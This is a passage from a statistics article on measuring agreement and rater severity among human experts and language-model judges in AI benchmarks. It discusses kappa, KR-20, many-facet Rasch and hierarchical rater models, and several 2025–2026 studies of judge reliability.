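F1 = 2 × joint verdicts / (2 × joint verdicts + disagreements)

and macro F1 is the average of the values for "met" and "not met". *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses it because plain accuracy can mislead when most criteria get the same verdict. In the skewed table above, F1 is 0.95 for acceptance and zero for rejection, so macro F1 is 0.47. In the balanced table it is 0.90.

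| Benchmark | Measure | Between experts | Judge with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | Macro F1 | 0.728 | 0.667 to 0.674 |
| PRBench, 101 tasks | Macro F1 | 0.813 | 0.802 (GPT-4.1) |
| PRBench, 101 tasks | Cohen's kappa | 0.589 | 0.605 (GPT-4.1) |
| GDPval | Average closeness of verdicts | 70.8% | 65.7% |

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. The figures in the table come from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation. Its developers tested several judges on English cases that the two benchmarks share. On 911 of the adaptation's own items, two physicians reached a macro F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 on the original benchmark as a whole. The paper analyzes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, who accepted 77.0%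 of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Those rates imply a kappa of a little under 0.4. The physicians disagreed most often on responses of middling quality.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a set of legal and financial tasks with rubrics written by professionals. Two experts and several judges, including GPT-4.1, graded the same responses. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so the difference is too small to interpret. A separate group of experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but that doesn't show whether two people would grade a response the same way.

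GDPval covers work from 44 occupations and has no rubric. Experts compare an AI system's work with a professional's and record a win, a loss or a tie. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) scores these as 1, 0 and 0.5 and defines agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two graders' scores. Graders who tossed coins would average 50% on this measure. If wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, correcting for chance would turn agreement of 70.8% into about 0.42 and 65.7% into about 0.31.

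Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and ordinal alpha are designed for ordered scores. They also find that agreement is highest for the weakest models, which they explain by saying that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. That is plausible, but if both graders prefer the professional's work 90% of the time, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so correcting for chance agreement would help in interpreting this finding.

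Comparing macro F1 or kappa across benchmarks is risky for the same reason. For the two raters with 95% accuracy, macro F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.72 when the share of responses that meet the criterion rises from 50% to 95%. PRBench's higher figures may reflect clearer criteria or just a more even mix of verdicts.

Pooling verdicts from different criteria can also raise kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with one criterion that 80% of responses meet and another that 5% meet. If two raters ignored the responses and guessed at random, accepting at those two rates, kappa would be zero on each criterion but 0.58 over the pooled verdicts, because both raters would usually accept the first criterion and reject the second. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the grades in PRBench, so part of their kappa of about 0.6 could come from this effect. The effect should be smaller in HealthBench, where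 differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variance in verdicts and guessing in this way would give a kappa of about 0.16. Reporting kappa for each criterion avoids the problem.

### How much agreement is enough?

Many evaluators accept a judge if it agrees with experts as often as experts agree with each other. This is reasonable if the judge's errors are independent of the experts' errors. Suppose two experts each err on 10% of verdicts, independently of each other. They agree 82% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with each of them 82% of the time is then about as accurate as they are. But a judge that shares their mistakes can agree with them more often than that and still be less accurate than they are.

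The rule also needs enough data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares a judge with three senior physicians on 159 items. Each physician is measured against the shared verdict of the other two, with a fourth settling their disagreements. The judge passes if its macro F1 reaches the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval includes their average. A smaller study produces a wider interval, which makes it easier for a poor judge to pass under the second condition.

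Agreement among model judges alone is even less informative about accuracy. In *RECOM* (2026), three language models scored 10,000 post-answer pairs, with an alpha of 0.898 for relevance and 0.853 for faithfulness. These values show that replacing one of the three models with another would change the scores little, but not that a person would give similar scores.

The four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for magistrates, ranked the tested models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Judges can agree this closely on rankings and still often disagree about which responses deserve a point, because each model's score is an average and disagreements about single responses can cancel out.

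### Zhu's experiment

All these coefficients need at least two sets of verdicts. Estimating a judge's reliability from one set would take less work, and educational testing has statistics that look suitable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of them on answers whose correct verdicts were already known.

The best known is the *Kuder–Richardson coefficient*, or KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no criteria ranks the responses. For K criteria,

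KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the criteria's variances / variance of the total scores)

If the criteria are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the variances of the individual criteria, and KR-20 is zero. If responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten *elements*, the claims that a full answer would contain. Each answer included a random selection of these elements. Where an element was absent, Zhu inserted a misleading sentence on the same topic 65% of the time and otherwise left a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged whether each element was present. It returned usable verdicts on all ten elements for 180 of the answers. The other 30 answers belonged to three questions, two of which had no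 answers with a full set of usable verdicts.

The judge got 85 of the 1,800 verdicts wrong, or 4.72%, nearly always by being too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of absent elements (95% interval 5.5 to 15.5%) and rejected only 0.1% of those present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

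KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts. The error-free figure follows from how Zhu built the answers. Each element was present in about 55% of them, so the variances of the ten elements add up to about 2.47. The error-free totals had a variance of 4.67, and 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67) is 0.52. KR-20 therefore doesn't measure the judge's reliability here, because a judge that made no errors would also have scored 0.52.

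The two coefficients were nearly equal partly by luck. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The judge's real errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which made the verdicts within an answer more alike and raised KR-20 back up. With only 13 questions left, the data are also compatible with a difference of about 0.07 in either direction.

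The simulations show more clearly how much KR-20 depends on the answers being scored. Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in completeness. When every answer had the same 50% chance of containing each element, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When that chance ranged from 10% for the poorest answers to 90% for the best, it averaged 0.68. KR-20 can even be slightly higher for a worse judge if the answers vary more. It was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate who scored a more varied set of answers.

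The other two statistics concern a pass mark. The *dependability index* compares how far true and observed scores lie from the pass mark. *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* estimates how often a pass or fail matches the one that a much longer checklist of the same kind would give. For a pass mark of five elements, Zhu found these values:

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
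| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |

The last row is the only one where a perfect judge scores better than the real one. The 0.928 is generous because it excludes the 30 answers without usable verdicts. Counting those as wrong decisions lowers it to 0.795. The study used one judge, and the answers repeated the checklist's wording exactly, so a judge would probably make more errors on ordinary responses. Neither limitation affects the argument about KR-20, which depends on the formula.

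### Why one judge cannot reveal its own reliability

One judge with one prompt produces a table with responses as rows and criteria as columns. Suppose the judge credits every answer with mentioning the expansion valve, even those that don't. The table is then identical to the one a perfect judge would produce if every answer did mention it, so no calculation on the table can reveal the error. A judge that is too lenient towards a well-written answer makes that answer look as if it contains more elements than it does. Errors that follow neither pattern look like ordinary variation in what the answers contain.

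Running the same judge again doesn't solve this. In a pilot with 20 responses, Zhu's judge gave identical scores on both runs, which implies a reliability of 1.000 however well or badly it judged. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly repeatable verdicts even though they clearly favoured answers in one position.

Checking a rater requires either varying something about the rater or knowing the correct verdicts. In the study described earlier, Choi and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions to see how much the scores depended on it, and they took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model was unfit to judge. Zhu objects that this reliability, too, depends on how much the responses differ in quality, so the same judge could fall below 0.7 on one set and exceed it on another. Finding a mistake that the judge makes under every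 wording requires correct verdicts for at least a sample of the responses.

### Which quantity answers which question

The table combines Zhu's recommendations with the coefficients for two or more raters.

| Question | Quantity | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do two raters give the same yes-or-no verdicts? | Percent agreement, kappa and the four counts, for each criterion | Two raters on the same responses |
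| Do raters give similar scores on an ordered scale? | Quadratic weighted kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if there are more raters or missing ratings | At least two ratings for many of the responses |
| Do raters rank the systems alike? | Kendall's W or a rank correlation between the systems' averages | Two or more raters for every system |
| How often is the judge wrong, and in which direction? | Rates of false acceptance and false rejection, for each criterion | Correct verdicts |
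| How often does the judge make the right pass-or-fail decision? | Share of decisions that match the correct ones | Correct verdicts |
| Does the wording of the judge's instructions matter? | Variance in scores between wordings | Several wordings on the same responses |
| Do the criteria rank responses consistently? | KR-20 | One set of verdicts |
| Would a response still pass with a different sample of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis consistency and accuracy | One set of verdicts |

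## Adjusting scores for severe and lenient human raters

Agreement coefficients can show that two raters differ, but they don't change the scores. An item response model can estimate each rater's severity and adjust the scores for it.

### A term for the rater

The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Michael Linacre published in 1989, adds a term for the rater to the partial credit model:

log[P(x) / P(x − 1)] = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold x

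A rater with a severity of 1 lowers the log odds of every higher score by 1 logit, which has the same effect as making the criterion 1 logit harder. Suppose two sales reports are each scored from 0 to 3 on ten criteria, all with a difficulty of 0 and thresholds of −1, 0.5 and 2. Report A is better than report B, but a severe rater scores A and a lenient one scores B.

| Report | Quality | Severity of its rater | Quality minus severity | Expected points out of 30 | Expected points from an average rater |
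| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 20.9 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 15.0 |

The worse report scores about six points higher. An analyst who knows the severities can convert the two totals to 0.5 and 1.5 logits, add each rater's severity back, and recover the true order. The last column shows what psychometricians call *fair scores*, the scores expected from a rater of average severity.

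"Average" here means the average of the raters in the study, which analysts usually set to zero. If every rater on a panel is too lenient, the fair scores will also be too high, and analysts can't detect this from the ratings.

### Why raters must share responses

The analyst can estimate the difference in severity between the two raters if they also score some of the same reports. Suppose that, on the criteria where their scores differ by exactly one point, the lenient rater gave the higher score 37 times and the severe rater 5 times. The estimate is the natural logarithm of 37/5, which is 2.0. Everything else in the formula cancels out, as the thresholds did in the earlier comparison of two systems.

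Now suppose the severe rater scores every report by one system and the lenient rater scores every report by another. The totals of 15 and 21 could mean that the second system is better or that its rater is more lenient. Scoring more reports this way wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because adding one logit to a rater's severity and one logit to the quality of everything that rater scored leaves every probability in the model unchanged.

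An analyst can compare two raters who scored none of the same responses if a third rater links them. If rater 1 shares some responses with rater 2, and rater 2 shares others with rater 3, the analyst can compare raters 1 and 3 through rater 2. This indirect comparison is less precise. If the two direct comparisons have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.30, the indirect one has a standard error of 0.42. Random assignment can also substitute for shared responses, because each rater then gets responses of about the same average quality, but it doesn't help when each rater sees only one system.

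*Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes's guide for the Council of Europe, describes a design that deliberately links the raters. Eighteen raters scored 307 essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Two raters scored each essay, and one rater also scored two essays from the workload of each of the other 17. Despite training, the raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, almost a third of the spread in the candidates' proficiency. On a scale from 2 to 5, the fair average was 3.00 for the most severe rater and 4.23 for the most lenient.

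These data also show that raters who agree with each other can both be severe. Raters 13 and 16 agreed on 12 of their 20 shared essays, one of the highest rates of any pair, but they were the two most severe raters in the study. Rater 13 and the lenient Rater 03 agreed on only 5 of 21, and Rater 03 gave the higher score in all 16 disagreements. A candidate whose essay went to Raters 13 and 16 would have received two consistent scores that were low because of which raters were assigned.

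### Central tendency, halo and drift

Raters can have other habits that a single severity term doesn't describe. *Central tendency* is the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. A *halo* effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or one striking feature, affects their scores on separate criteria. *Drift* is a change in a rater's standards over time, for example through fatigue.

To detect central tendency, an analyst can give each rater a separate set of thresholds. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses this version of the model but describes the thresholds inconsistently. It first links avoiding high and low scores to closely spaced thresholds, then treats a large standard deviation of the thresholds as a sign of central tendency. The formula shows which description is right. The table compares two equally severe raters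 on a scale from 0 to 3, for a criterion of difficulty 0.

| Rater's thresholds | Chance that a response of quality 0 scores 1 or 2 | Chance that a response of quality 2 scores 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 62% | 80% |
| −3, 0, 3 | 95% | 24% |

Widely spaced thresholds indicate central tendency, because the rater uses an extreme score only when a response is very good or very bad. The second description is therefore correct, provided the thresholds are in order. Thresholds of 3, 0 and −3 have the same standard deviation, but a rater with those thresholds would give the response of quality 0 a score of 1 or 2 only 5% of the time.

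Halo is harder to remove. If a summary's fluency leads a rater to overrate its accuracy and coverage, the error affects only that summary, so it doesn't show up as leniency. Halo also raises KR-20, as the clustered errors of Zhu's judge did. According to the Council of Europe guide, a many-facet analysis can examine halo only indirectly, for instance by looking for raters whose scores fit the model unusually well or badly.

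The standard model assumes that raters do not drift and that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) relax both assumptions in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Their model allows a rater's score to depend on the quality of the work the rater scored just before, and allows the rater to become better or worse at distinguishing quality during the session. Fitting it requires a record of the order in which each rater scored the work, and enough ratings per rater to estimate the extra terms.

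### Nineteen summarisation systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI released with a 2020 study of training from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 systems, including human-written summaries and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The models are long out of date, so the results are useful for showing how the method works, not for ranking current systems.

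On 371 summaries with at least two raters, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s and seldom used the bottom of the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also showed strong central tendency.

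Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average of any model. A model trained on summaries of the same kind of news article came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw averages were misleading because some systems had more lenient raters than others.

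The study gives only weak support for this explanation, though it may be right. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If every rater does that, a severe rater lowers every system's average by a similar amount, which should rarely change the order. Part of the change also appeared without adjusting for raters, when an ordinary partial credit model fitted to averaged ratings moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second.

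Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single model with all the systems in it, so they fitted one model per system. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparing quality across fits requires an assumption, such as that the raters of each system were equally severe on average. But the adjustment was meant to remove differences in average severity. They present the study as a proof of concept, and it shows that the choice of model can change which system comes first, but it doesn't establish that the adjusted ranking is correct.

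### An interviewer that seemed not to improve

Rater severity can also distort comparisons of one system's scores over time. In a preliminary working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. The rubric's nine groups of criteria covered matters such as latency, interruptions and conversation structure. The average across the groups, in standard deviations, served as an index of how well the agent worked.

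Reviewer A scored every batch, alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Zhang and Esposito used a simpler model than the many-facet Rasch model, with the score itself in place of the log odds:

score = state of the agent in that batch + effect of the reviewer + noise

Reviewer B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A within the same batches. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%, so who scored an interview predicted its score far better than when it took place.

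From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. In the August batch, reviewer B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.79 gives 0.34, the amount by which his arrival lowered the average. Without that effect, the average would have risen by 0.48. Over the whole period, after Zhang and Esposito smoothed out noise between batches, the adjusted index rose by 0.53, whereas the raw scores had shown almost no trend.

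No single correction would have worked for the whole rubric. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations more severe than reviewer A on latency but only 0.13 more severe on conversation structure. He was more lenient about critical failures, such as a lost connection, which he reported less often. The reviewers differed most where they had to judge degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze.

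The adjusted rise depends on several assumptions:

- Within a batch, the difficulty of an interview didn't affect which reviewer scored it. This matters because the reviewers were linked by scoring different recordings from the same batch, not the same recordings.
- The difference between the reviewers stayed constant. It actually varied from 0.53 to 0.90 over the nine batches they shared, more than chance would explain, but reviewer B was always the more severe.
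- The reviewers didn't both become more lenient. If they had, the result would look exactly like an improvement in the agent.
- The interviews in different batches were comparable. The share for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and from June fewer applicants came through referrals.

Zhang and Esposito checked the second assumption using reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment. These rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the 0.102 in the adjusted data. But this check relies on one person's scoring for the whole study, and before 21 May there was nobody to compare her with. Two regular reviewers are also too few to establish whether a difference of 0.79 is typical.

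Support tickets provided evidence that didn't depend on the reviewers' scores. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and by about 7% a month relative to the number of interviews. The number of interview tickets didn't fall, but interviews and technical tickets grew faster. This supports the direction of the adjusted trend but not its size, since candidates don't report every failure and almost any two steady trends would agree. The tickets also can't confirm the spring results, because the firm only began recording them consistently in May.

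The reviewers' overall impression of the interviews, rated from 1 to 10, showed no clear trend even after adjustment. The rate of critical failures rose to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5%. Adjusting for differences between reviewers makes the index scores fairer, but it doesn't show whether the index covers everything that makes an interview good.

### Several ratings of one response

The main objection to the many-facet model is that it can treat several ratings of one response as independent evidence about the system that produced it. Suppose a system completes five tasks, each with an information value of 0.61, as in the earlier partial credit example. With one average rater, the standard error of its ability is 0.57. If ten such raters score all five responses, the model treats the 50 ratings as separate evidence, and the standard error falls to 0.18. But if the raters always agree, the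 other nine add no information about the system, which has still attempted only five tasks.

This is the problem of local dependence again, now between raters instead of criteria. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, answer it with a model in two stages. In the first stage, each response has an *ideal score*, the score that a perfectly consistent and unbiased rater would give. It depends on the test-taker's ability through the partial credit model. In the second stage, each rater reports the ideal score with some error:

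P(rater gives k) is proportional to exp(−(k − ideal score − shift)² / (2 × spread²))

A rater with a negative shift is severe, and a rater with a large spread is inconsistent. One rater in the data had a shift of −0.25 and a spread of 0.72. If a response's ideal score is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, that rater would give it a 2 with probability 0.52, a 1 with probability 0.32 and a 3 with probability 0.12. Adding raters can help determine the ideal scores of five responses, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only five responses.

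Patz and colleagues tested the model on a mathematics exam from Florida, in which 38 raters scored the work of 557 pupils. For five pupils, they report how the width of the 95% interval for ability changed as they added data. The averages over those five pupils are:

| Data | Average width of the interval, in logits |
| --- | --- |
| 3 questions, 2 ratings of each answer | 2.47 |
| 11 questions, 2 ratings of each answer | 1.71 |
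| 11 questions, 6 ratings of each answer | 1.69 |

Adding eight questions narrowed the intervals by almost a third, while tripling the number of ratings hardly changed them. One pupil's interval widened, perhaps because the additional raters disagreed about that pupil's work.

The hierarchical model also fitted the Florida data far better than the many-facet model, even after a penalty for its 38 extra parameters. Those parameters let raters differ in consistency, so the better fit doesn't come only from treating repeated ratings as dependent. In simulated data, the many-facet model's intervals were too narrow. For a pupil of average ability, its interval was 1.26 logits wide, compared with 2.18 under the hierarchical model. However, Patz and colleagues generated those data from the hierarchical model, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

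Linacre replies in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* that the right model depends on the raters' role. If they are independent experts with their own views of good work, each rating adds information, as another test question would. If they are meant to act as scoring machines that all give the same correct score, further ratings only check the first one. Raters are usually told both to use their expertise and to conform. Linacre also criticises the second stage of the hierarchical model for treating raw scores as equally spaced. A very lenient rater's most probable score could lie above the top of the scale, and he argues that the way the model handles this exaggerates the rater's leniency.

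Linacre's distinction is useful for rubrics. A second rater mainly catches mistakes when a question has one right answer, such as whether the monthly totals are correct. How persuasive a summary is may have no single right answer, and ten readers can describe its effect better than one. But even ten independent experts are judging the same report, so the objection is strongest when an evaluator uses repeated ratings to estimate a system's ability.

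A many-facet model can also include the missing dependence. Mignemi and colleagues add a term for how well a particular subject does on a particular item. Every rater who scores that item shares the term, much as criteria shared the task effect described earlier. An evaluator who can pay for only 100 ratings will usually learn more about a system's ability from 50 tasks with two raters each than from ten tasks with ten raters each.

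## Language models as raters

Analysts who apply the many-facet model to language-model judges assume that each judge has one severity, uses the steps of the score scale consistently, and stays the same throughout the study. However, a judge's scores may depend on the wording of its instructions, and its provider may replace it with a new version.

### Judges on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language-model judges rate social media comments with a questionnaire already calibrated on human ratings. Its ten questions ask, for example, whether a comment insults a group or calls for violence, and nine of them have five possible answers. The calibration used ratings that 11,143 people gave to 50,070 comments to place the comments and the questions on one scale of hatefulness. People wrote the comments, so the results show how the judges use a rating scale but not how well they grade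 AI work.

When Sachdeva and Boudol built a new scale from the judges' ratings alone, it ranked 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But all nine judges were more lenient than the median person, which here means they tended to give comments higher scores for hatefulness. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

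A single severity for each judge didn't describe its ratings well. In 30 of the 90 combinations of judge and question, the judge was significantly more lenient or more severe than its overall severity predicted. Judges were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. A comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was rated as dehumanizing by 65% of people and 22% of judges. If judges of AI work vary as much between criteria, subtracting one severity from all of a judge's scores will overcorrect some criteria and undercorrect others.

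Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable judges significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, it cut the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by nearly half.

The question about violence shows that judges can agree well on a scale that doesn't work as intended. Krippendorff's alpha for the nine judges was 0.758, yet the thresholds between the five answers were disordered. Alpha came from 70 comments and the thresholds from 5,990, so the two results don't describe exactly the same ratings. Agreement at the ends of a scale can hide confusion in the middle, where partial credit is awarded. Suppose two judges both give a 1 to 45 comments and a 5 to another 45, and on a further ten one gives a 2 and the other a 4. Alpha with squared differences is 0.95, although the judges never agree on a middle grade.

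Disordered thresholds occur in human data too. The human version of the scale also merges the five answers to this question into two, because that improved its calibration.

### Rewording the instructions

Choi and colleagues tested whether small changes in the wording of the instructions affect a judge's ratings. They used four wordings and fitted a graded response model for each judge and criterion. Each wording has its own slope and thresholds, but the quality of a response is the same under all four. *Marginal reliability*, one of the model's two measures of consistency, is the usual reliability ratio, with the variance of the quality estimates as the stable part and their average squared uncertainty as the error.

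The other measure, *prompt consistency*, compares four wordings of the prompt. For each wording, it groups responses that got the same score, takes the variance of quality within each group, and averages these variances over the groups. The measure is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. For example, averages of 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22 give 0.07, which is below Choi and colleagues' limit of 0.10.

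Prompt consistency measures whether different wordings of a prompt separate responses equally well, but not whether they produce the same scores. If one wording lowered every score by a point, it would still group the responses the same way, so the measure would not change. Evaluators who report average scores should therefore also compare the averages across wordings.

None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion, though GPT-4o met them on three of four criteria for news summaries. On image tasks, marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but no judge met the standard for prompt consistency (values from 0.16 to 1.32). The judges' scores correlated with people's scores at 0.2 to 0.5 on text but hardly at all on images. A judge can therefore have excellent marginal reliability while measuring something other than what people see in the images.

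More detailed instructions often helped. GPT-4o's prompt consistency value for the naturalness of dialogue, where lower is better, improved from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason before scoring lowered the value to 0.01. But asking GPT-4o-mini to reason made it less consistent, raising its value from 0.21 to 0.47.

Choi and colleagues also measure alignment with people in two ways. The first takes the difference in median quality between a rater's highest-scored and lowest-scored responses, and divides the judge's difference by the human one. Most of the ratios were above 1, and the largest was 4.40. The second is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average amount the judge's quality estimates would have to move to match the distribution of the human estimates. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.61.

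The distance is a weak test of alignment because it ignores which response has which estimate. If the estimates are spread symmetrically around zero, a judge that exactly reversed the human ranking would have a distance of zero. Choi and colleagues suggest that a large distance with a ratio near 1 indicates a lenient or severe judge, but this is doubtful because each fit assumes that quality averages zero, so the thresholds would absorb most of a uniform leniency. The plain correlation with human scores is easier to interpret.

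### The 0.7 cutoff

Zhu objects to Choi and colleagues' cutoff of 0.7 because a judge's marginal reliability also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. A judge could therefore fail the cutoff while a less accurate one passed, if the two were tested on different sets of responses. If a judge's quality estimates have an error variance of 0.25, its reliability on a varied set of responses, where quality has a variance of 1, is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. On a more uniform set with a variance of 0.4, its reliability is 0.4 / 0.65, or 0.62. A worse judge, with an error variance of 0.40, would have a reliability of 0.71 on the varied set.

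Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether dialogue replies were understandable, but between 0.79 and 0.86 on the coherence of the same replies. Understandability was a yes-or-no question, and if nearly every reply was understandable, there was little variation to measure. On factual consistency in summaries, four judges fell below 0.7. One of them, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.66 there and at least 0.89 on the other three criteria.

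Reliability also depends on the number of possible scores. When GPT-4o rated the same replies for naturalness, its reliability was 0.57 with three possible scores, which is unfit by the cutoff, and 0.95 with five, which is excellent.

Zhu accepts the rest of the design. Varying the wording isolates part of the judge's contribution to the scores. An evaluator can report the variance between wordings directly, rather than as a share of a total that includes the spread of the responses. However, Zhu finds that three wordings are too few to estimate this variance precisely. Testing several judges on the same responses also prevents differences between sets of responses from affecting how their reliability compares. But the judge with the higher reliability coefficient isn't necessarily more accurate, because errors that cluster within responses can raise the coefficient.

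### Twelve judges of school essays

Checking a judge's severity requires human scores for the same responses. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, using a rubric with five criteria worth up to 200 points each. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays, each already scored by two trained raters. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

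On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who chose a judge by correlation could pick either of these two without noticing how lenient or severe it was. The human scores came from commercial-style practice marking with no record of who marked which essay, but the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the accuracy of those scores.

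Trained human raters differed much less than the model judges did. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15 to 33% of it. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because a larger group tends to have a wider range, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that implied by the two human raters' scores.

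Severity also varied with the quality of the essay. Judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Some of this is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that were marked too generously, and any second rater will tend to score those lower. To check this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with another person's. The pattern remained on two of the four sets, vanished on one and reversed on the last. Adding the same number of points to all of a judge's scores would therefore correct its severity on some tasks but not on others.

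The audit's results on halo are less clear. In the registered analysis, judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people, but the judges used the Portuguese rubric and the people used the English ones. When Sunkavalli compared both on the same English rubrics, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Adding judges to the analysis raised the human raters' halo values from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, so halo figures from different studies are hardly comparable. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 among the cheaper models. This could be a useful precaution for any rubric whose criteria are meant to be separate.

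Scoring an essay repeatedly with the same judge gave stable scores but did not make them more accurate. One or two scores per essay were enough for a dependability of 0.80, but on three of the four English sets, the best judge differed from the human scores at least as much as the two trained raters differed from each other.

### When the version changes

Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. In every pair, the average scores the two models gave differed by more than chance would explain.

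| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next would see its pupils' scores fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. The school may not be able to switch back. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so the English essays have one judge fewer.

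Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found much smaller effects. They compared successive releases of MiniMax models and increasing sizes of Qwen3 as judges on four sets of human judgments. Accuracy differed by a statistically clear amount in only two of 18 comparisons between one model and the next, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next never changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

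The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. In three of the four datasets in Yang and colleagues' study, the judge chooses the better of two answers, and a judge that becomes more severe towards both will still choose the same one. A new version of a judge can therefore choose between answers as accurately as the old one but give quite different partial-credit scores. The order of the answers can also bias comparisons. The newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order.

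### Hard for people, hard for judges

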